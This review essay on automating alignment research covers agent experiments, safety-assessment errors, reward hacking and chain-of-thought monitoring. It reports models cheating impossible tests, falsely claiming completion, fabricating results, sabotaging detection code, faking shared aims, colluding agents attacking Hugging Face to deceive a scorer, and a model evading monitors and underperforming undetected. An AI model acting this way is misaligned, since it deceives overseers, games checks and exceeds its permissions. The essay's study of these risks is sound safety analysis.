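The August study also included a small test of the plan in which each generation of AI systems helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of ten alignment failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

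Sonnet 5 came close with only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but Sonnet 5 was only trying to raise its score on this audit, while the production training had to prepare a model for everything its users might do. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

The two models were also nearly equal in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. So the test provides little evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

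### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them a score to raise. The study took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent had to investigate the question and write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

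One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was close to alignment. It concerned the personas that language models adopt, including how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power and internet access. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents in the August study.

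The persona paper got a 2 ("Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents had handled all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and objected mainly to the work that followed.

The agents discarded promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

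The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. Each could send drafts to another AI model for review, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

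The model and the software around it don't seem to be the only reasons the agent failed. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the new agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It also used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving little to develop the one it chose. The researchers plan to test more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

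Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and the full records for the paper that is now public, so others can check their judgement.

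A bigger problem for comparing the agents with people is that no person tried to answer the same questions in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. The agents' work fell short of the standard of a good conference, but a human researcher's work might have too in the same time. Still, a shortage of time can't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early or left so much of their budget unused.

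The same model thus found successful training methods in one study and wrote two rejected papers in another. The presence of a score is one difference between the studies, and the length of the tasks is another. In the August study, a team could try 150 short experiments, each starting in a fresh session with a file recording what the agent had already tried. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work on a single project for days, and they gradually stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start, such as the limit on the paper's length. Some of their failures may be due more to the duration of the project than to the openness of the question.

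### Where the agents' skill came from

Neither of Anthropic's studies isolates the effect of imitation, because the Claude models behind the agents, like other current frontier models, were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. The agents could also spend days trying methods and checking their scores. The studies can't separate the effects of training from those of this search, because they didn't test how a base model would do with the same tools, or how good the agents' methods would be if the agents never saw a result.

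In the August study, 98% of the proposals for sycophancy built on one published technique, in which the model learns from its own answers that don't flatter the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one response over another. So most of these ideas began in the human literature, and the agents improved them by trial and error. AI judges also rated the winning methods about as novel as the human ideas, scoring them 39 out of 100 against 36 for sycophancy and 42 against 41 for power seeking.

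Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which an AI judge rejected the agents' unoriginal proposals, and the novelty scores of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66. In later tests with Petri, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Wen and colleagues say the agents in their April study succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and they describe one method, Overlap Density, as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels fit best with how the strong model already groups similar examples internally, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. The researchers could still understand how it worked, and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. Overlap Density goes beyond what these researchers expected, but it uses familiar statistical tools, so it could still be a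 new combination of ideas that people had already written about.

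## Does the skill carry over to alignment questions that have no score?

The experts who rejected the agents' two papers could at least see what was wrong with them. It would be worse if agents wrote papers that were wrong but convinced the experts. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce such papers and lead a developer to release a dangerous model, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

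Suppose a developer uses one generation of agents, Agent N, for the research needed to align the next, Agent N+1. Before releasing Agent N+1, the developer needs to estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If Agent N+1 passes, it helps to assess Agent N+2, and so on up to superintelligence.

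Bowkis and colleagues consider how the plan could fail when the agents are not scheming but the developer is confident in a mistaken assessment. They set aside two other ways it could fail. Agent N could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align Agent N+1, though the developer would then know that the problem remained.

### How training can hide errors

Nobody can safely give Agent N+1 the opportunity to cause serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models that are safer to experiment on. Someone then has to judge how far a good result on a substitute applies to Agent N+1, and how to combine many results into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic mistakes in both judgements, so a reviewer's approval doesn't reliably show that a conclusion is correct.

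Training on that approval teaches the agent the reviewers' mistakes. It can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's first 100 papers contain ten coding slips, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten unjustified conclusions, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch ten errors and miss ten. Training penalises only the errors they catch, so it mostly removes the slips. If the next 100 papers contain one slip and nine unjustified conclusions, the reviewers will catch about two errors and miss about eight. The number they miss will have fallen by less than 20%, compared with about 80% for the number they catch.

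Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to optimise agents for it more strongly. They also expect some of the agents' mistakes to differ from human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name the model taking the test could see. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from its style even if the file had a harmless name.

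Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow. Errors could also spread through the measures agents use. People invented performance gap recovered, the measure that Anthropic's agents tried to raise. If agents start to invent such measures themselves, a flaw in one will affect every later project that uses it.

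Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect hidden errors but don't estimate how common they would be. Their evidence from current models concerns errors that people have caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but they don't measure how often such work gets past a careful reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

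### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume that the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans, is the right way to understand the agent's behaviour. A developer who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident.

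They give no figures, but the effect can be very large. As an illustration, suppose the developer starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the theory is right, each paper's experiment is three times as likely to give a reassuring result when the agent is not scheming as when it is. All ten results are reassuring. If the developer treats them as independent and takes the theory for granted, then

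odds of scheming = 0.25 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

or about one in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in that case the experiments give reassuring results equally often whether or not the agent is scheming. The calculation becomes

odds of scheming = 0.25 × [0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025

which is a probability of about 2.4%, or one in 41. The risk is more than 5,000 times what the developer thought, although none of the papers misreported its results.

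In this example, the first three papers lower the probability from 20% to 3.2%, and the other seven lower it only to 2.4%. Another 90 papers of the same kind would make almost no difference. But one equally informative paper that didn't rely on the theory would lower it to about 0.8%. A laboratory with thousands of agents can easily produce the 90 papers, but it may struggle to produce the independent one, because its agents share their weights and training data and may all take the same theory for granted.

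The developer could diagram which results depend on which assumptions, as engineers do in some safety assessments, but this helps only with assumptions somebody has noticed. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Having an agent pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

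A reader of Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* made the related objection that a field that relies on one model loses much of the protection of having different groups criticise one another's work. The reader added that a developer can't check an agent's judgement separately, because even routine work is full of small choices, such as which results to plot.

### Why trial and error helps less here

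Other sciences also depend on fallible judgement and still make progress. Physicists gave up the aether because later experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

Carlsmith makes the same comparison with research that aims to make AI more capable. A developer can try again if a model's bad advice ruins a training run, but may not get a second attempt if that advice leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful model is safe.

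A long record of safe releases would also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the assessments put the chance of scheming at 1% for each generation, but the true figure is 10%. The chance that ten generations in a row are safe would still be about 35%, compared with 90% if the assessments were right. A developer could go through ten generations without learning that its method understates the risk tenfold.

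### Does practice on scored tasks generalise?

None of this would matter much if a model that became excellent at scored tasks also developed good judgement about everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something like this. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compared reinforcement learning with early next-token prediction. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, and its skill didn't transfer well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not well.

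Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel objected that if models really generalised, Amodei wouldn't need to emphasise tasks with checkable answers. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which is why he is almost sure the approach will work. His small remaining doubt was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

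Bowkis and colleagues answer that the successes so far are mostly on tasks people can judge. Good writing, for example, is hard to define, but readers can recognise it, so developers can train models on readers' opinions. That training may explain why models write well, without any transfer from mathematics or code. It would not work for judgements that the readers themselves get wrong.

This weakens Amodei's evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong. To test the two explanations, a developer could train a model only on tasks with checkable answers and see whether it also improved at a fuzzy task on which it had received no human feedback. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei but adds that skills work less well outside the tasks a model trained on. To assess safety, the developer would need to know how large that drop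 is. Two of Amodei's own difficult cases can also be checked eventually, by whether a spacecraft reaches Mars and whether a gene-editing method works. Success at these wouldn't show that a model can judge evidence about scheming before anyone knows the answer.

### Getting by with less generalisation

Leike relies less on this kind of transfer. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says Anthropic's research on supervising AI made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were its focus for much of 2025. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help. He still thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable", partly because researchers have found ways to measure so much of it. They can measure weak-to-strong training by performance gap recovered, and a finished model's behaviour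 by having an AI auditor try to provoke it into misbehaving. Where no measure exists, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it when the agents find loopholes.

One of Leike's examples shows how an experiment can test a worry about interpretation. A model might behave well in an audit because it recognises the test. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed that data. The finished model noticed tests less often and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well mostly because it recognised tests, it should have behaved worse.

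Leike also suggests that a laboratory could make up for agents' poor research taste by letting them try many ideas, keeping the most interesting findings, and having the agents replicate those many times. Replication would remove lucky results, but the replications could all share a mistaken assumption. He adds that decisions about taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. This is a good reason to expect automation to speed up research, but even a quick decision can determine whether the experiments that follow measure the right thing.

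His main answer to hidden errors is that people can understand the work of a researcher at their own level. He accepts that this won't be true of more capable models. Developers aligning those models would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't inspect and only partly trusted.

### Training models to seek the truth

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer responds to an objection he attributes to Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The objection is that people want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model they train will repeat their bad ideas. Clymer's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and onlookers couldn't tell who was right. People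 judging an AI system's research might have the same difficulty.

Clymer proposes training models to improve their own beliefs. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, without needing to know the right conclusion. They would choose questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. A developer could train several agents under slightly different conditions, have them spend the equivalent of many months researching and debating whether to release a model, and then combine their answers.

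This is a form of process supervision, and it assumes that good habits of reasoning will persist on questions too hard to grade. Clymer thinks research ability will generalise to harder work, because a model whose skills didn't extend to complex tasks would not yet be catastrophically dangerous. He is less sure that honesty will generalise. He finds it plausible that, by default, an agent would learn a great deal about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear, because its training rewarded it for seeming reasonable. His proposal therefore works only if the agents are mostly trying to do their job at the start and can notice and correct one another when they begin to drift.

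As a fallback, developers could train agents to imitate the most reasonable people they can find across the political spectrum, then let the copies research and debate for a long time. Clymer argues that if the copies were faithful, trusting them would be at least as good as trusting people. Byrnes's argument about continual learning is a problem for this fallback, because during years of research a copy would have to keep learning as the person would.

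A commenter on the post objected that the worst AI research is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replied that agents would learn to find subtle mistakes insofar as people can identify them. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about the mistakes that people can't identify. A grader who has never thought to question the theory behind the ten papers will not mark an agent down for relying on it. Clymer's method should still help where people generally reason well but hold a false belief, because an agent with good habits could correct the belief.

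Another commenter thought agents could be very useful without matching people's judgement. If they could do week-long machine learning tasks cheaply, they might speed up safety work by five to ten times even if they had no interesting ideas. By the formula for automation, a speedup that large would require machines to take over 80% to 90% of the work. A critic doubted that such tasks make up so much of the work, because researchers often need to understand the details of an experiment to learn anything from it. Their disagreement depends on whether ordinary machine learning research can make AI systems safe enough to take over the research, or that requires a deeper theory of intelligence.

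### Judging the researcher as well as the research

Someone who can't check a piece of work may still be able to judge the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, an expert can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while other readers can ask about the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most judgements combine both kinds of evidence. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

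Reviewers usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get things right, but they may have no such evidence about an AI system. They may therefore have to check an AI system's paper more thoroughly than a colleague's, even if the two papers are equally good.

One way to judge the process is to study how a model's skill generalises. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. They could also look inside the model for evidence that it is trying its best, which would give them more reason to trust work they can't check.

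The physics example works best if the step from level 2 to level 3 is much like the step before it. Bowkis and colleagues explain why the two steps may differ. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. Since they can't reliably grade such designs, they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The model might become very good at this, but like any forecaster, it would take those tests as given. If they all miss some form of dishonesty, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the gap.

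### Using experiments to check arguments

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because experiments provide feedback, and then using large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods of supervision. In one method, two copies of the model would argue for opposite answers and the physicists would decide between them. A method that regularly led the physicists to the right answer would deserve some trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

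Conceptual questions seldom have known answers, so Carlsmith suggests creating test cases that do. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could also build a simulated society, ask a model what will happen in it, and run the simulation to check the answer. He points out that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion.

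He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a safe AI researcher as capable as top human researchers without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. He thinks building a safe superintelligence would require this kind of conceptual work, but that the AI researcher could help with it.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether empirical work can come first. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers. The commenter thought one group of researchers had unknowingly made a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replied that finding such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, but that once someone suggests it, further experiments can probably test it, which makes it empirical research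 by his definition.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can check a model's conclusion that a paper is missing no key ideas. If the model identifies a missing idea, a person can usually check it. Carlsmith thought this was similar to asking a model for a more efficient network design, where people can test the suggestion. But this problem is more serious for safety assessments than for most other research, because a developer who misses the most important objection to a safety assessment may release a dangerous model, while one who misses the best network design only loses some efficiency.

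Dividing an assessment into smaller questions, as in iterated amplification, doesn't fully solve this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to Agent N+1. Existing methods also rely on the answers being easy to combine, which is true of the steps in a proof but not of ten probabilities that depend on a shared assumption.

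### Who decides what to measure?

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) defines empirical research more narrowly than Carlsmith does. Empirical work is designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual work includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He acknowledges that researchers now do both together, and that designing the measure is often the hardest part of an experiment. But he expects AI systems to automate empirical work first, because it requires almost the same skills as making AI more capable.

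By this division, the agents Chen and colleagues tested did empirical work, after the people who chose the benchmarks had done much of the conceptual work. More agents like these would make good measures more valuable but would not produce them.

Cotton-Barratt's remaining category is direct alignment work, making a particular system more aligned. He compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science. An AI system might check another model's training data for harmful examples or supervise that model during training. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cared somewhat about being aligned would help decide how its own training should change it.

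He warns that people may learn to build aligned systems before they learn to measure alignment accurately. Choosing the system that scored best could then give a worse result than following the developers' best guess about how to train one. Developers would find it hard to know when they are in that position, since trusting a guess over a measurement is also a common mistake. Cotton-Barratt thinks direct work could in principle make systems entirely safe, but that people would struggle to be confident of this without better conceptual research. He thinks automating conceptual research well would approximately solve the alignment problem.

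### Exceeding researchers without a score

If experts can't reliably judge an answer, their preference for a model's answer over a colleague's doesn't show that the model is better. Training may only have made the model more persuasive. Better evidence would come from questions that people settled after the model's training data ended.

Clymer suggests leaving everything after 2020 out of a model's training data and testing whether it can make superhuman forecasts and discover the main results of the following years. Developers could do the same with alignment research from 2020 to 2025. To compare the model with people, they would also need a record of what researchers believed at the time, because anyone asked today already knows what happened. Training a large model on old text just for this test would be expensive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data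 ended earlier, because more research has appeared since then. They also propose taking a project that researchers have completed, giving an agent the notes and code up to a certain date, and comparing the agent's next steps with what the researchers did.

Such tests should cover groups of related findings as well as single ones. Suppose a model correctly gives each of ten findings a 90% chance of holding up. If the findings are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they either all hold up or all fail, it is one in ten. Scoring the findings separately would not show whether the model understood how they were related, so Bowkis and colleagues want to test agents on sets of events that are known to be related.

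Researchers can also use questions that are easy for experts but hard for other people. They could ask non-experts to judge a model's work with different kinds of help, then have experts grade those judgements. This would test supervision methods on problems that are too hard for the people supervising, although experts still know the answers.

Testing a model against later discoveries can show that it judged a question better than a whole field did, for example by doubting the aether early, but only if the field has since corrected its mistake. The test is also limited to questions that people eventually answered. A model could outperform researchers on all of them and still fail on a problem that people can't solve, or whose solution they wouldn't recognise.

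## What risks does training on outcomes bring to a research model?

Bowkis and colleagues assumed that the agents doing the research were not deliberately sabotaging it. That assumption is harder to defend for a model trained on outcomes, because such training can reinforce reward hacking.

### How a reward reinforces cheating

Suppose a developer trains a model on research tasks and has a program score the results. If the program can't tell an honest solution from one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, training makes both more likely. What the model learns then depends on how often each kind succeeds. If 2% of its attempts at a task succeed honestly and 1% succeed by cheating, a third of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. If a harder task cuts honest successes to 0.1% and cheating still succeeds 1% of the time, cheats make up ten of every eleven reinforced attempts, and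 if the task is impossible to solve honestly, they make up all of them.

Developers can set impossible tasks by accident, for example when a file is missing or a test rejects every correct answer. A developer with thousands of automatically generated tasks is unlikely to find every impossible one.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to cheat, and research projects are long. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of finding a flaw in the scoring, it will find one in about 2% of two-hour tasks and 38% of 48-hour tasks. The agents in both of Anthropic's 2026 studies found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

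Training on scores may also lead a model to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes this tendency. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend worth watching. Reasoning about grading does little harm if the score covers everything that matters, but a score for a research project usually covers much less.

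### From cheating to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that cheats on coding tests can also be untrustworthy well beyond them. They started with a model trained only on prediction and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

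The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims while privately reasoning about other ones. When asked a simple question about its goals, it pretended in this way about half the time.

The most worrying result for alignment research came from a task that a safety team might give a model. When researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code 12% of the time. At that rate, a project with 20 independent pieces of such code would have a 92% chance of at least one sabotage attempt.

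One explanation is that the model learned from human text that cheating goes together with other kinds of bad behaviour. Invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Say that 5% of the characters in the training text are generally dishonest and cheat at 90% of their opportunities, while the other 95% cheat at 2% of theirs. The chance that a character who cheats is generally dishonest is then

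0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

Training a model to cheat could therefore move it towards the dishonest kind of character, with everything else that such a character does.

This explanation fits inoculation prompting, the most surprising of the countermeasures that worked. The researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. In the example, honest characters with permission to cheat would do so as often as dishonest ones, so cheating would not be evidence of dishonesty and the figure would stay at 5%. The model in the experiment still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

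Preventing the cheating also stopped the misbehavior from spreading. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations was less effective. It made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations was effective. A developer who had tested this model only in conversation could have concluded that it was ready to do safety research.

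The researchers made cheating much more likely than normal by describing the methods to the model and choosing tasks with known flaws. The experiment is good evidence that cheating can lead to sabotage, but it doesn't show how often this happens when a developer is trying to prevent it. Released models seem to cheat without the broader malicious behavior. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports no clear cases of deceptive actions unrelated to the task and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

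### How often do current models cheat?

Anthropic measures cheating by giving its models coding tasks that have no honest solution. It runs the tasks once without any warning and once with an instruction to do exactly what the task describes, ask if anything is unclear, and report failures honestly. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
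|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The models hardly differ without the instruction, but the newest one follows it much better. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is probably real, but the smaller differences could be luck. The instruction doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without the instruction and 31.6% with it, according to the same summary of the Mythos tests. Mythos Preview cheated less, at 13.3% without the instruction and 3.8% with it.

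OpenAI's models have become worse on a similar test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task 29% of the time. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gives a rate of 7% for GPT-5.4.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that its abilities were hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR didn't consider any of these values reliable. A comparison between a model and human researchers would also be unreliable if the model's score included undetected cheating.

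Cheating is far less common in ordinary work than on impossible tasks, which are designed to provoke it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a check on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. In about one task in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples of such behaviour was making up research results. At that rate, a laboratory that gave such a model 10,000 tasks would get serious misbehaviour in about 25 of them, without knowing which ones.

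Some of this misbehaviour directly affects written research. Forkast describes a case from OpenAI's tests in which Sol changed a research draft to claim a verified calculation that it had not done. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives five examples of how the model falls short of human researchers. Two involve fabrication, and in three the model ignored a correction. According to the same card, Opus 4.8 is much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in code unreported, so at least one kind of honesty that matters for research has improved.

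Newer models look better by their developers' own measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's one in 400, because the companies counted different behaviours and used different units. The card also mentions a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In research, where others build on each result, false confidence may do more damage than a rare attempt to bypass a restriction.

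### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a program through one particular security flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

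By the investigation's estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found the other agents while doing so. Within hours they could produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it.

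The attack grew out of this effort. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held information that would show how the scorer worked, and Wijk and colleagues found that this seemed to be a stronger motive than stealing answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack took part. In their own records, agents usually targeted the automated scorer. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

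Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result would help others cheat. The simplest account of reward hacking, in which each agent tries to raise its own score, doesn't explain this. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training to collaborate might. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. METR wants future investigations to cover this, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's questions include whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. The incident is therefore consistent with outcome training having caused the behaviour, but doesn't prove it.

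It does show that agents can be skilled at research without having good aims. The agents divided a large problem into projects, assigned the work, tried to avoid duplicating it, and ran experiments to learn how an unfamiliar system behaved. A developer would want all of these abilities in an automated alignment researcher.

The investigation was partly automated alignment research. The investigators had six days to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not have done this in time without GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth of it. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.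 They did not notice Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

### Less informative reasoning

Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives because they had the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. A chain of thought can reveal things the finished work leaves out. Forkast reports that when Sol cheated, it often left this out of its summaries for users but called it cheating in its chain of thought.

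GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, states that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning.

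These findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to hide something. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if monitors rely on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less in it may get fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

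Outcome training could make reasoning less readable because the reward depends only on the result. A model that reasons in a private shorthand gets the same reward as one that reasons in clear English if both reach the same answer, and more if the shorthand saves enough effort to solve an extra problem. Astra's design may also have made its reasoning less readable. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of their work without writing it down. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

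### Would an imitator be safer?

A model that learned only to imitate careful people would have no score to exploit. Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators are probably safe, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and imitation training works against poor imitations. By contrast, they argue, a model that maximises reward could understand exactly what people want and still choose whatever gets the most reward.

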